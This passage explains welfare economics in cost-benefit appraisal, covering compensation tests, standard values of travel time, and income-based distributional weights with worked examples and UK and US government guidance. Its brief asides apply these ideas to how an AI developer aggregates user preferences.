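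Another problem, named after Boadway, arises when a policy changes prices. *The Welfare Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Boadway, 1974) describes it. For example, an island might have a fixed stock of food and fuel, which its people have already traded until no further exchange could benefit everyone. If some income then passes from farmers to fishers, who spend it differently, prices change. The total willingness to pay for the change is positive, even though there is no more food or fuel than before and the fishers could not make up the farmers' losses and still be better off.

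The reason is that the analyst takes the new prices as given when she works out how much income each islander would need to be as well off as before. At those prices, everyone's old purchases together would cost exactly the island's total income. But each islander could be as well off as before for slightly less than her old purchases would cost, by buying more of whatever has become relatively cheap. These small savings add up to a positive total, but the islanders couldn't all make them at once, because the island would run out of the cheap good.

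Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, conclude that a positive total doesn't guarantee that the winners could compensate the losers, even if payments cost nothing to make. They also find that households would need almost identical preferences of a special kind to rule out contradictory rankings. Roughly, every household would have to spend an extra pound in the same way.

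A bypass barely changes most incomes and prices, so neither paradox is likely to affect its appraisal. The paradoxes matter more for large reforms. Zerbe and Scott say that reversals are unlikely with ordinary technical progress but can easily arise when laws or institutions change. The lack of actual compensation matters for projects of any size.

### Do gains and losses even out?

Zerbe and Scott would drop the compensation test. They defend unweighted totals by arguing that governments carry out many projects, so someone who loses from one will probably gain from others. If every project has a positive total, most people should come out ahead in the end.

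They tested this with a computer simulation. Each run had up to 100 projects, all with benefits greater than their costs. A lottery decided who benefited from each project, and the winners shared the benefit equally. Everyone paid for the projects in line with American income tax, so the top 10% of earners paid about 70% of the cost. After around 20 projects, roughly 90% of people were better off overall, and adding more projects barely changed that figure. The remaining 10% or so reflects the highest earners' large tax bills. When everyone paid the same amount instead, the whole population ended up better off in most runs.

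The result held despite a fair amount of bad forecasting. Even when 40% of the chosen projects turned out to cost more than they were worth, an average of 78% of people came out ahead. The result was more sensitive to repeated luck, which one version modeled by letting a gain from one project raise a person's chances of gaining from the next. At least 90% of people came out ahead in 91% of runs when the increase was less than 10%, but in only 60% of runs when it was anywhere up to 30%.

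But the simulation leaves out the problem with the two towns, because every winner gets the same amount of money regardless of income. With real willingness to pay, the method of choosing projects helps the same people win repeatedly. If the government faced the choice between projects A and B every year, it would pick A every year. Even if each town proposed one road a year, and the hours saved by each road were drawn at random from the same range, the richer town's road would have the larger total in pounds five times out of six.

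Zerbe and Scott acknowledge that there are probably more worthwhile projects for the rich than for the poor, because the rich are willing to pay more. One use they see for their approach is to steer later projects towards people who lost from earlier ones. That might well help, but it means choosing projects partly by who gains from them.

Hammitt notes that people who use this defence seldom name the alternative rule they have in mind. A government that always chose the road that saved the most hours could also expect gains and losses to even out, and the poorer town would win about half the time.

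### Leaving redistribution to taxes

A government that can't compensate each loser separately can still move money between income groups through taxes and benefits. Suppose it builds project A, raises taxes in the richer town by £200 a person and cuts them by £200 a person in the poorer town. The richer commuters pay £200 for time savings they value at £240. The poorer commuters get £200 instead of project B, which they value at £160. Both towns prefer this package to project B, so building a road is a wasteful way to help the poorer town, by its own residents' standards.

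Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser turned this idea into a general argument in 1979, and Louis Kaplow developed it further. In *On the (Ir)Relevance of Distribution and Labor Supply Distortion to Government Policy*, Kaplow (2004) concludes that in basic cases the analyst can ignore both a policy's effects on distribution and the way income taxes discourage work, because the effects of the policy and of an accompanying tax change cancel out. As Hammitt explains the method, the analyst imagines a tax change at each income level that exactly cancels what people at that level gain or lose from the policy. Everyone is then as well off as before. Provided the policy doesn't otherwise affect how much people work, the government's revenue changes by exactly the unweighted total of those gains and losses. If that total is positive, the government has money left over and can cut everyone's taxes.

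This is a better argument than Kaldor's because governments already have a tax system, whereas few have any way to compensate the losers from a particular road. One objection is that taxing high earners discourages them from earning, so giving a pound to someone poorer costs society more than a pound. But projects and regulations that favour the poor can have the same effect. Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, explains that if a regulation's benefits shrink as people's incomes rise, each extra pound of income is worth less to them and they have less reason to earn it. For example, a rule that reduces ground-level ozone may do most for people who can't afford air conditioning and keep their windows open in summer. Someone who starts earning enough to buy air conditioning loses part of that benefit.

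Hemel imagines one exception, a rule that sets a minimum distance between rows of aircraft seats. It would favour tall people, who earn more on average, but nobody grows taller by earning more, so the rule would not change anyone's reasons to work. Project B looks rather similar, because a commuter in the poorer town who gets a pay rise keeps her 40 hours unless she moves away. The road might therefore help the poorer town with less harm to incentives than a tax cut for low earners.

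According to Hammitt, Harberger argued that the benefit of redistributing through a project is worth no more than it would cost to do the same through taxes. The road in the earlier example costs the richer town £200,000 and gives the poorer town time savings worth £160,000, so the richer town pays £1.25 for each pound of benefit. If the tax system can deliver a pound to the poorer town at a total cost of £1.10, the government should use taxes and not build the road. If taxes would cost £1.50, the road is cheaper, and the government would be wrong to reject it on the basis of an unweighted total.

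Real tax systems also lack the precision that the argument needs. The Norwegian Government committee says there is only limited scope for taxes that redistribute without distorting people's choices. An income tax also cannot distinguish between two people who earn the same. If a third of the richer town's residents worked from home, those residents would pay the extra £200 and get nothing from project A. Hammitt treats this as a limit on all the arguments for leaving distribution to taxes, since policies often affect people with the same income very differently.

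The biggest problem is that a possible tax change may never be made. If the government builds project A and leaves taxes alone, the poorer town gets nothing. Fleurbaey and Hammitt identify one case in which this would not matter much. If the government had already redistributed money as well as it could, an extra pound would do society the same amount of good at every income level, so small shifts between people would make little difference. But when taxes affect incentives, even the best available tax system may not reach that point. An analyst who uses this defence is therefore making a judgement about the whole tax system, and the appraisal of a road provides no evidence for that judgement.

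### What could change hands when people disagree about an AI system

Each of these defences needs a way for losers to share in the gains, through a payment, a tax cut or another project. Hammitt gives this as a reason to add up money instead of health when the justification is compensation, since governments can move money between groups but can hardly move health. Similarly, if an AI system sets bus fares, the passengers who lose from its decisions could in principle get money back, but if it ranks patients waiting for a kidney, those who move down the list can't get part of another patient's kidney.

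Suppose most users want a chatbot to discuss a frightening diagnosis gently, and the developer makes that the default. A user who wanted a blunt answer is worse off, but the developer can't compensate her in reward points, which are worth nothing outside the model. A discount might work, and auctions over AI outputs would involve actual payments. Letting her change the setting would remove the conflict, so she wouldn't need compensation.

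The developer could also let her have her way on another default. To make that a fair exchange, the developer would need to know how much she cares about each one, which her choices between pairs of responses don't reveal. Nor can the developer assume that her gains and losses will even out. Someone who wants blunter medical answers than most people may well want blunter legal and financial answers too, and so lose to the majority each time. If the developer has no way to compensate her, it can't defend the total by saying that compensation is possible, and has to justify the weights used in the total.

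## One standard value of time for everyone

An unweighted total in pounds gives richer travellers extra weight, and some governments avoid this by valuing everyone's time at the same rate. For the two towns, an appraiser could use the average of £8 an hour instead of £12 for one and £4 for the other. Economists call this a standard value, or equity value. It removes the effect of income on the total, but also every other difference between travellers, including how much they mind the journey.

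### Predicting choices and judging schemes

A government that uses a standard value still needs to know what travellers would actually pay in order to forecast what they will do. Fowkes (2010), in *The Value of Travel Time Savings*, gives the example of a toll road that saves drivers 15 minutes for €5, or €20 per hour saved. The traffic forecast depends on how many drivers value an hour at more than €20, which can't be worked out from an average. If a toll road serving the two towns charged £10 per hour saved, a forecaster who assumed everyone valued an hour at the average of £8 would predict no traffic, although every commuter in the richer town would use the road.

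Economists therefore distinguish behavioural values, which predict what travellers will choose, from appraisal values, which measure how much a scheme is worth to society. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) warns that its standard values can't predict how many people will choose a particular route or way of travelling.

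In Britain, when a scheme involves a road charge, forecasters divide travellers into three income groups with different values of time. But Dekker and colleagues report that appraisers then value the scheme's benefits at the standard rate.

Mixing the two can make a gain look like a loss. Suppose a passenger values an hour at £25 and pays £15 extra for a train that saves her an hour. She is £10 better off, but an appraiser who values her hour at £8 records a loss of £7. Börjesson and Eliasson discuss a similar case, published by the economist Robert Sugden in 1999, in which a subsidised high-speed railway would relieve congested roads and charge high fares to well-off passengers. An appraiser who uses a standard value may conclude that passengers who chose to switch to the train are worse off for it.

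### National practice

Governments differ in how far they standardise. The table covers personal travel, including commuting, since most countries treat travel on an employer's business separately.

| Country | What the official value depends on |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Purpose only (commuting or other) |
| United States | Distance, with a separate rate for long trips by air or high-speed rail |
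| Sweden | Purpose, mode of transport and distance |
| Norway | Purpose, mode of transport and distance |
| Netherlands | Purpose and mode of transport |

The U.S. Department of Transportation sets the value of travel time as a fixed percentage of national median household income, divided by 2,080 hours a year to give an hourly figure. It prefers the median to the mean because the median reflects typical travellers better and is barely affected by very high incomes. California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), lists the federal values as $21.80 an hour for local personal trips and $28.20 for trips between cities. The federal *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2022) let applicants for federal money use local data for many inputs but required them to value travel time at the national rate. A road in a rich county therefore got no advantage from its drivers'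 incomes.

The Swedish transport agency, Trafikverket, publishes Sweden's values in its guidelines, *Analysmetod och samhällsekonomiska kalkylvärden för transportsektorn* (2024). *ASEK 8.1* (Broberg, 2026) summarises the latest update, which changes few of them. The Netherlands used to have a standard value but switched to separate values for each mode of transport after a new national study. In 2025, Dekker and colleagues found that all three countries still had separate values by mode.

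Börjesson and Eliasson knew of no country that sets values of time by income. Income can still affect the official values indirectly. Bus passengers are poorer on average than drivers, and a lower value for bus travel partly reflects that.

Fowkes defends standard values for taxpayer-funded schemes because a government that used behavioural values would tend to build new roads in the richer parts of the country. Denmark chose a single value of 67 kroner an hour for all modes in 2007. Flügel (2014) recounts in *Accounting for User Type and Mode Effects* that the Danish study's steering group thought policymakers would find an analysis most relevant if it treated everybody equally.

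Some people who plan long roads also criticise the single value. *Appraisal biased in favour of urban schemes, say researchers* (Forster, 2014) reports complaints that the British system favours schemes within cities over schemes between them and that local values would strengthen the case for upgrading the A9 in Scotland. People generally pay more per hour saved on a long trip, and a value that ignores distance does not reflect this.

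### Income inside the British average

Rizzi and Steimetz describe the British figure as the value of time at the average income. This is a common description, but it isn't quite how the department calculates the figure. Dekker and colleagues list four options that the team behind the 2014/15 study considered:

1. Average the estimated values, including the differences due to income.
2. Treat every traveller as having the average income, and then average.
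3. Leave income out of the statistical model.
4. Average as in option 1, but apply the government's official income weights.

The department uses option 1. In the two towns, options 1 and 2 both give £8 if every commuter counts equally. But the British average gives longer trips more weight. If the richer commuters travel twice as far and so count twice as much, option 1 gives £9.33, while option 2 still gives £8. Everyone then gets the same official value, but richer people have had more influence on it.

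The team recommended option 1 only if the official values varied by trip purpose and nothing else. If the department also wanted separate values for, say, London or long trips, the team preferred option 2, because otherwise those travellers' higher incomes would raise the official values for their trips. The team rejected option 3 because a model without income would attribute some of income's effect to other factors. Option 4 seemed impractical in 2015, but the department has since commissioned research on it.

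The 2003 and 2015 studies also recommended that the department use values that differ by income for large schemes and for schemes that charge users. The department did not adopt this advice, and its treatment of income in appraisal has hardly changed since 1987. One reason for caution is that appraisers rarely know the incomes of the people who use a particular road. This reason is weaker for schemes that charge users, because the traffic model already divides travellers by income.

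### More weight for people who mind travel less

As before, the change in welfare from a road is s₁θ₁h₁ + s₂θ₂h₂ + …, where s is the social weight on each person's wellbeing and h is the hours she saves. An appraiser who uses a standard value V calculates

total in pounds = Vh₁ + Vh₂ + …

The two match term by term if s₁ = V/θ₁, s₂ = V/θ₂ and so on. A standard value therefore weights people in proportion to 1/θ, as Rizzi and Steimetz show. Every hour counts for V pounds however much wellbeing it brings, so a unit of wellbeing counts for more when it goes to someone who gains less from each hour saved.

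This makes no difference when everyone minds travel equally, as in the original two towns. But suppose the poorer town has quieter roads, and its commuters mind an hour of driving only 0.4 times as much as commuters in the richer town. Their value of time falls from £4 to £1.60, and the average of the two towns falls to £6.80.

| | Project A (richer town) | Project B (poorer town) |
|---|---|---|
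| Hours saved | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Gain in utility | 4 | 3.2 |
| Total at commuters' own values (£12 and £1.60) | £240,000 | £64,000 |
| Total at the standard value (£6.80) | £136,000 | £272,000 |
| Total corrected only for income (£8 and £3.20) | £160,000 | £128,000 |

Project A now brings 25% more utility, but an appraiser who uses the standard value picks project B, because that value makes a unit of utility in the poorer town count 2.5 times as much as one in the richer town. A developer who rescales every annotator's scores to a common range can similarly reduce the weight given to the preferences of people who care a lot.

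The last row shows the remedy that Rizzi and Steimetz propose. The appraiser keeps each commuter's θ but divides it by the same λ for everyone, here the λ of someone who earns the average £40,000. This removes the effect of income and leaves the difference in how much people mind driving. Choosing another common λ would change both totals by the same percentage, so it can't affect which road ranks higher, though it can affect whether either road is worth its cost.

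Travellers' choices reveal only θ/λ, so the appraiser has to assume how fast λ falls with income. The table assumes an η of 1. If η were larger, the same £1.60 would mean that the poorer commuters both care more about money and mind driving more than the table assumes. Project B would bring more utility than project A for any η above about 1.2.

Someone might also accept the 1/θ weights and hold that an hour of anyone's time should count the same for society. Flügel thinks this principle is hard to dismiss. But Rizzi and Steimetz find that appraisers apply it inconsistently, weighting taxes differently from time.

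Suppose project B costs £150,000, funded by a £75 tax on each of the 2,000 commuters in the two towns. At £6.80 an hour, the benefits of £272,000 exceed the cost. But £75 is worth 6.25 hours to a richer commuter and almost 47 hours to a poorer one. For all the commuters together, the tax is as bad as losing 53,125 hours, and the road saves only 40,000. An appraiser who applied the same weights to the tax as to the time savings would have to value an hour at £2.82 and reject the road. That figure is the harmonic mean of the two towns' values of time, and no government uses the harmonic mean.

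### A faster tram or a cheaper bus

Problems also arise when a scheme changes what travellers pay. Dekker and colleagues imagine a government that can fund either a tram or bus lanes for a low-income housing estate. The tram is faster, but its tickets cost more. Suppose, for illustration, that the tram saves 15 minutes a trip and costs £1.20 more than the present bus, while bus lanes save three minutes and leave the fare unchanged. The residents value an hour saved at £4, and the standard value is £8.

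| Gain per trip | Tram | Bus lanes |
|---|---|---|
| At the residents' own value | −20p | 20p |
| At the standard value | 80p | 40p |

The residents would be worse off with the tram than with their current bus, but an appraiser who uses the standard value recommends the tram. Fowkes notes that something like this is said to have happened in south London, when the Croydon Tramlink replaced cheaper buses to the New Addington council estate. Some passengers may have paid the higher fare because they had to get to work, even though they didn't think the time saved was worth it.

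The same mistake can happen without a tram. Suppose a subsidy could make each bus trip either six minutes faster or 60p cheaper. The residents would rather have the lower fare, because six minutes is worth 40p to them. The appraiser uses the standard value, which makes six minutes worth 80p, and so chooses the faster trip.

Adjusting the value of time for income wouldn't help here, because that also raises the residents' value above what they would pay. The error comes from adjusting the value of their time but not their fares. If the appraiser doubled both the value of time and the fares, the tram would be valued at −40p and the bus lanes at 40p, in the order the residents prefer. Dekker and colleagues say that distributional weights should ideally apply to a project's whole effect on each income group, not just to time savings.

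### When to correct for income

Börjesson and Eliasson conclude from cases like these that an appraiser should correct for income when taxpayers fund the scheme, fares stay the same and travellers keep the benefits. In that case, an appraiser with a fixed budget should rank projects by θ divided by a common λ, as in the last row of the table for the two towns.

If a public authority controls the fares, the appraisal would use the travellers' own values of time. The authority can spend its money on shorter trips or lower fares, and the travellers' willingness to pay shows which they would prefer. Whether a poor district should get more public money is a separate decision.

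They would also use travellers' own values when the benefits pass to somebody else. If a new road in the poorer town raises rents by everything the commuters would pay for it, the landlords receive £4 for each hour saved. An appraiser who used £8 would count an extra £4 that nobody receives. The income that matters in this case is the landlords'. If they are richer than the average taxpayer, £4 does less good in their hands than it did in the taxpayer's.

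Börjesson and Eliasson never recommend one value of time for everyone, because the appraiser should keep differences in θ in every case. Someone may well care more about ten minutes on the way to work than about ten minutes on a Saturday bus trip to a museum, and a single value would hide that difference.

Real schemes rarely fit one case exactly. Börjesson and Eliasson lean towards behavioural values because governments control many fares and fuel taxes, and rents and prices usually absorb some of the benefit. The point about fares is strongest for an authority that runs buses as well as building bus lanes, and weaker for a roads agency that must spend its whole budget on roads. Fowkes suggests a compromise based on who pays. If users covered 60% of a scheme's cost through new charges, 60% of the time savings would count at the users' own value and the rest at the standard value. If their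 own value were £4 an hour and the standard value £8, the average would be £5.60 an hour.

### Why Britain and Sweden disagree

How much this matters depends on how much values of time differ because of income. Börjesson and Eliasson tested this with Sweden's 2008 national survey. They assumed that λ depends only on income and that θ does not depend on it, which they admit takes "a certain leap of faith". They then recalculated each traveller's value of time as if she had the average income.

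The averages changed little. The largest changes were an 18% rise for short, non-commuting bus trips and a 10% fall for car commuting. For trips of similar length and purpose, bus passengers still had the lowest values and drivers the highest. This is the evidence for their view that differences in θ matter more than differences in income, and they were content to use different values for each mode.

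The British team found a similar pattern in 2014/15 but drew the opposite conclusion. It expected bus passengers to have the highest values of time because it considered buses the least comfortable way to travel. Among commuters, however, bus passengers had the lowest values, even after the team adjusted for income. The team took this as a sign that the adjustment had not removed all the effects of income, and it recommended averaging values across modes.

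Dekker and colleagues suspect that the Swedish adjustment was also incomplete. They compared average income with the average value of time in 15 groups of Swedish trips. Income accounted for about 63% of the variation in the value of time before the adjustment and 59% after it. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that income caused the remaining differences, because the groups with higher incomes also made different kinds of trip, and people with jobs and children may be both better paid and more pressed for time.

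Part of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data. People in a hurry tend to avoid the bus, so drivers may have higher values of time because they are busier, regardless of income. Börjesson and Eliasson count this as a real difference in θ that an appraiser should keep. Dekker and colleagues group it with income, as a difference between travellers that standard values are meant to remove. Sweden's incomes are unusually equal, so its government has less reason to worry that using separate values for each mode will favour the rich.

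### Separating the bus from its passengers

National surveys usually ask drivers about driving and bus passengers about buses, so they can't show whether a difference comes from the vehicle or from the people in it. Flügel used a Norwegian survey that asked many respondents about two modes, the one they had used and the one they would have taken instead. These are the values of an hour on trips of more than 100 km:

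| | In a car | On a bus |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers whose alternative was the bus | €19.7 | €17.0 |
| Bus passengers whose alternative was the car | €15.4 | €12.8 |

An ordinary survey would show only the €19.7 and the €12.8, a gap of €6.9. The same drivers would pay €2.7 less to save an hour on a bus than in a car (top row), perhaps because a passenger can read or sleep. The other €4.2 is the difference between the two groups when both are on a bus. The estimates are rough, and most of their confidence intervals overlap.

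Flügel proposes a separate standard value for each mode, averaged over the whole population instead of only its current users. With the Norwegian data, this raises the bus value from €11.8 to €13.4 and lowers the car value from €18.8 to €18.3. The remaining gap should mostly reflect comfort, though the survey did not ask everyone about every mode.

He illustrates the effect with a road that 5,000 people use by car and 5,000 by bus each day. A new lane could save every bus passenger an hour if it were reserved for buses, or every driver an hour if it were open to all. If nobody switches between car and bus, the daily benefits are as follows.

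| Value of time | Bus lane | Open lane |
|---|---|---|
| One standard value (€17.7) | €88,500 | €88,500 |
| Separate values from current users (€11.8 and €18.8) | €59,000 | €94,000 |
| Separate values from the whole population (€13.4 and €18.3) | €67,000 | €91,500 |

Flügel's method keeps the difference in comfort that a single value would discard. But it removes every difference between people, not only differences in income. Two bus passengers get the same value even if one is rushing to work and the other is enjoying the view, so within each mode the weights are still proportional to 1/θ. The method is also hard to apply. A later Norwegian study had trouble separating the two effects for some groups, because people struggle to answer questions about a mode they rarely use. Norway's official values still come from each mode's current users. Dekker and colleagues nevertheless recommend that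 Britain consider the method for its next national study.

A planner who wants to help poorer bus passengers might instead multiply their benefits by a distributional weight, such as 1.2. Flügel warns against combining this with a single standard value, which already raises the value of their time from €11.8 to €17.7. The weight would raise the bus lane's benefits to €106,200 and make it the better choice, but only by favouring bus passengers twice. If the planner applies the weight to the passengers' own value of time, the bus lane is worth €70,800, still less than the open lane.

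## Weighting gains and losses by income

A planner who multiplies bus passengers' benefits by 1.2 could as easily have picked 1.1 or 3. Economists usually avoid such arbitrary numbers by calculating each person's distributional weight from her income:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

The elasticity of marginal utility, η, is the rate at which λ falls as income rises. If η is the same at every income, λ is proportional to 1/income^η. A person's weight is their λ divided by the λ of someone on the reference income, usually the national median or mean. A weight of 2 means a pound does this person twice as much good as it would do someone on the reference income.

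| Person's income | η = 1.0 | η = 1.25 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.4 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the reference | 4.00 | 5.66 | 6.06 | 6.96 | 8.00 |
| Half the reference | 2.00 | 2.38 | 2.46 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| Equal to the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice the reference | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Four times the reference | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

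If η is 0, every weight is 1 and the analyst is back to Harberger's unweighted total.

With the two towns' average income of £40,000 as the reference and η set at 1, a commuter on £60,000 gets a weight of 0.67 and a commuter on £20,000 gets a weight of 2. Project A's £240,000 becomes £160,000, and project B's £160,000 becomes £320,000. B is now worth twice as much as A, as it was when measured in utility. B comes out ahead at any η above about 0.37, so choosing between the projects doesn't require a precise value.

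### How economists estimate η

One method of estimating η uses surveys in which people rate their satisfaction with life. Suppose people on £40,000 rate their lives half a point higher, on average, than people on £20,000. If people on £80,000 rate theirs another half a point higher, η is 1, because each doubling of income adds the same amount. If they rate theirs only 0.41 points higher, η is 1.3. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell applied this method to six surveys covering more than 50 countries in *The marginal utility of income* (2008). Their estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and their combined estimate was 1.26. The method assumes that a step from 5 to 6 on the scale represents the same gain in wellbeing as a step from 7 to 8, and that rich and poor people use the scale in the same way.

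Economists can also work backwards from income tax. Suppose a parliament sets taxes so that everyone gives up the same amount of wellbeing. Richer people then have to pay more pounds, and how many more depends on η. If a taxpayer gives up a share a of her whole income and a share m of her last pound, equal sacrifice implies

1 − m = (1 − a)^η, and therefore η = ln(1 − m) / ln(1 − a).

If someone pays 20% of her income in tax and 30% of her last pound, the implied η is 1.6. Under a flat tax, which takes the same share of every pound, it is 1. The weak point is the assumption about what parliament was trying to do, because tax rates also reflect lobbying, fear of driving away high earners and rates inherited from the last government.

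People's insurance choices offer evidence about η. A woman with an income of £40,000 and an even chance of losing half of it would pay up to about £11,700 for full insurance if her η were 1, and up to about £12,500 if it were 1.5. These amounts are so close that a small misunderstanding could account for the difference. For example, with an η of 1, she would pay up to about £12,500 if she thought the chance of the loss was 54%.

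Saving choices work in a similar way. A higher interest rate gives people a reason to spend less now and more later, but someone with a high η prefers to keep her spending steady. If the interest rate rises by one percentage point, a person's spending should grow by about 1/η percentage points a year more than before, which is one point if η is 1 and two-thirds of a point if η is 1.5.

In *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK*, Groom and Maddison (2018) estimated η using evidence from taxes, saving and insurance, and from how demand for particular goods responds to prices and income. The four methods gave similar results, with a central estimate of 1.5 and a confidence interval that excluded 1. Because the methods have such different weaknesses, their agreement is fairly good evidence for the estimate, though all four could still be biased in the same direction.

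Travel surveys suggest lower values. The British re-analysis with disposable household income gave an elasticity of 0.78 for commuters, and η can't be higher than that if richer people mind an hour of travel at least as much as poorer people do. But, as Batley and Dekker argued, a choice between two trips may reveal little about how λ changes with income, so the other methods probably deserve more trust. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) put the most likely range for η in the UK at 1 to 1.5. That range gives someone on half the reference income a weight between 2 and 2.83.

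### How much priority the worse off deserve

Even a perfect estimate of η would show only how much wellbeing a pound brings at each income, not how much one person's wellbeing should count against another's. An analyst who uses the estimate as it stands gives everyone's wellbeing equal weight, as the utilitarian function does.

Others think the same gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. An analyst who holds it also multiplies by a social weight. If that weight rises as income falls, with an exponent of 0.5, it is 2^0.5, or 1.41, at half the reference income. If η is 1.3, the full weight on a pound is then 2.46 × 1.41 = 3.48. An analyst could not use wellbeing surveys to determine whether the factor of 1.41 should be included.

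The methods of estimating η also differ in how much of this moral judgement they already include. Someone who buys insurance gives up some of her own money if things go well to have more if they go badly, so her choice doesn't show how much she should give up for a stranger. Tax schedules, by contrast, may partly reflect legislators' views about what the rich owe the poor. If a tax schedule implies an η of 1.5, part of that figure may already reflect priority for the worse off, and an analyst who adds a social weight would then count that priority twice.

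### Why the weights belong on the whole project

An analyst who weights poorer travellers' time savings but not their fares can approve a scheme that leaves them worse off, like the tram for the low-income estate. Leaving noise and pollution unweighted can cause the same kind of error. Suppose a road saves drivers £300,000 worth of time and imposes £100,000 worth of noise on the people who live beside it. The drivers earn twice the reference income and the residents earn half of it. Weighting only the time gives a net gain of £50,000 (£150,000 minus £100,000), but weighting the noise as well turns this into a net loss of £50,000 (£150,000 minus £200,000). The analyst can avoid both errors by working out each group's net gain or loss from the whole project and then applying the weight once.

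The weights should also apply to the people who pay for the project through taxes. If they are mostly well off, a pound of cost does less harm than a pound taken from someone on the reference income, so an unweighted cost makes the project look worse than it is. Weighting the cost also makes the choice of reference income less important. Suppose the median income is £30,000 and the mean is £36,000. Switching the reference from the median to the mean raises every weight by 27% if η is 1.3. Every project's benefits then rise by 27% relative to an unweighted cost, but if the cost is weighted too, the ratio of benefits to cost stays the same. Freeman and Groom advise the Treasury to think carefully about which of the two to use.

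Governments generally value lives saved at the same rate for everyone. Effects valued this way need different treatment, because adding an income weight would correct for income twice.

### Following the benefits to landlords and shoppers

Commuters who save time may not keep the benefit. Suppose most commuters in the poorer town rent their homes, while those in the richer town own theirs. After project B opens, more people want to live in the poorer town, and landlords raise rents by three-quarters of what the shorter journeys are worth. The commuters keep £40,000 and the landlords receive £120,000. If the landlords earn £80,000 a year, their gains get a weight well below 1.

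| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted total | £240,000 | £160,000 |
| η = 1.0, commuters keep everything | £160,000 | £320,000 |
| η = 1.0, landlords take three-quarters of B | £160,000 | £140,000 |
| η = 1.3, landlords take three-quarters of B | £142,000 | £147,000 |

If the analyst counts only the commuters' gains, the weights make project B look twice as good as A. Once she accounts for the gains that pass to landlords, B is slightly worse than A with an η of 1.0 and slightly better with an η of 1.3.

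Richer commuters who own their homes keep the gain, partly as a higher house price. Later buyers pay more for the shorter commute. Tenants with the same income would have lost most of the benefit, so the analyst needs to know who owns the houses as well as what people earn.

Freight raises the same issue. Suppose a new road saves a haulage company £100,000 a year, and its owner earns four times the reference income. With an η of 1, the saving has a weighted value of £25,000 if the owner keeps it. If competition forces the company to cut its charges, and supermarkets then cut their prices, the saving goes to shoppers. Its weighted value is then £100,000 if they earn the reference income, and more if they are poorer.

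Batley's report on British transport projects shows that analysts rarely have the figures for such calculations. An unweighted total largely avoids this problem, because a pound that moves from a commuter to her landlord still counts as a pound. With income weights, an analyst has to know which of them ends up with it.

### Two values of η in one Treasury

British government departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* when they appraise significant public spending. This edition, published in February, treats value for money as a balanced judgement that includes, where relevant, how costs and benefits fall on different social groups and places. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the edition's stronger guidance to use distributional weights where relevant. Freeman and Groom reported in June that the Green Book's weights used an η of 1.3.

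HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), also published in February, used a different value for η, 1.0. Discounting involves η because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound should do them less good. The Treasury assumed that spending per person would grow by 2% a year, multiplied this by η, and added 1.5 percentage points for impatience and the risk of catastrophe, giving a discount rate of 3.5% a year.

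With growth of 2% a year, the average person in thirty years would spend 1.81 times as much as the average person today. The part of the discount rate that reflects her greater wealth would reduce the value of her pound to 55p. But under the Treasury's formula for weights, a pound would be worth 46p if it went to someone alive today with 1.81 times the reference income. In the example with the landlords, project A comes out better using the Treasury's value of η for discounting, while project B comes out better using its value for weighting.

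The evidence that HM Treasury cited gives little support to 1.0. The Treasury listed 1.3 from Layard and his colleagues, 1.5 from Groom and Maddison, and its own earlier assumption of 1.0 from the 2003 edition of the Green Book.

A government could defend using two values of η if it cared more about inequality between people alive today than about inequality between generations. That moral judgement should probably appear as a separate social weight, where people could see it and argue about it. Freeman and Groom prefer simplicity and recommend an η of 1.25 for both purposes. Someone on half the reference income would then get a weight of 2.38 instead of 2.46. They describe this as giving 2.4 times more weight to the person's wellbeing, but the multiplier applies to her pounds, which a utilitarian weights more heavily so that her wellbeing counts as much as everyone else's.

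On its own, a higher η would raise the discount rate. But Freeman and Groom also reduce expected growth from 2% to 1.5% a year and subtract half a point for the possibility of rare economic disasters. Their formula gives

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

They compared this with government bond yields, a survey of experts and other interested people, and other countries' guidance, and settled on 2%. They then added 1% for the risk that public projects deliver the smallest benefits when the economy is doing badly, which brought the rate to 3%.

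The government has since adopted the 3% rate. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. Adopting the 3% rate doesn't commit the Treasury to an η of 1.25, because the reviewers treated their formula as one source of evidence among several.

Most of the review is about discounting, but Freeman and Groom also found that departments use distributional weights inconsistently, and they recommend using them routinely. Many of the academics and survey respondents they consulted thought the guidance on weights was underdeveloped. The Department for Transport has developed its own method for applying weights and published a review it commissioned of that method, *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026). The updates to transport guidance that followed the new Green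 Book, listed in the department's *Forthcoming change* (2026), cover discounting, private finance, the appraisal period and payments such as taxes and subsidies, but not income weights.

Pressure for change has come mainly from the regions. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) describes years of complaints that the Green Book was holding back investment outside London and the south-east. Income weights would help poorer regions, and Freeman and Groom suggest that the weights could change over time if a region is catching up or falling behind. Suppose a region starts at half the reference income and grows at 3% a year while the country grows at 2%. With an η of 1.25, its weight would fall from 2.38 to 1.65 after thirty years. A project whose benefits arrive late would therefore gain less from the weights than one that helps the region straight away.

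### The American weights of 2023

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies how to analyse the costs and benefits of regulations, mainly through a document called Circular A-4. The 2003 version asked agencies to describe separately who would gain and who would lose, so that officials could consider this alongside the total costs and benefits, but it gave no formula for weighting gains and losses by income.

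The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. The revision allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income and recommended an η of 1.4. With that η, a dollar would count as $2.64 for someone on half the reference income and as 38 cents for someone on twice the reference income.

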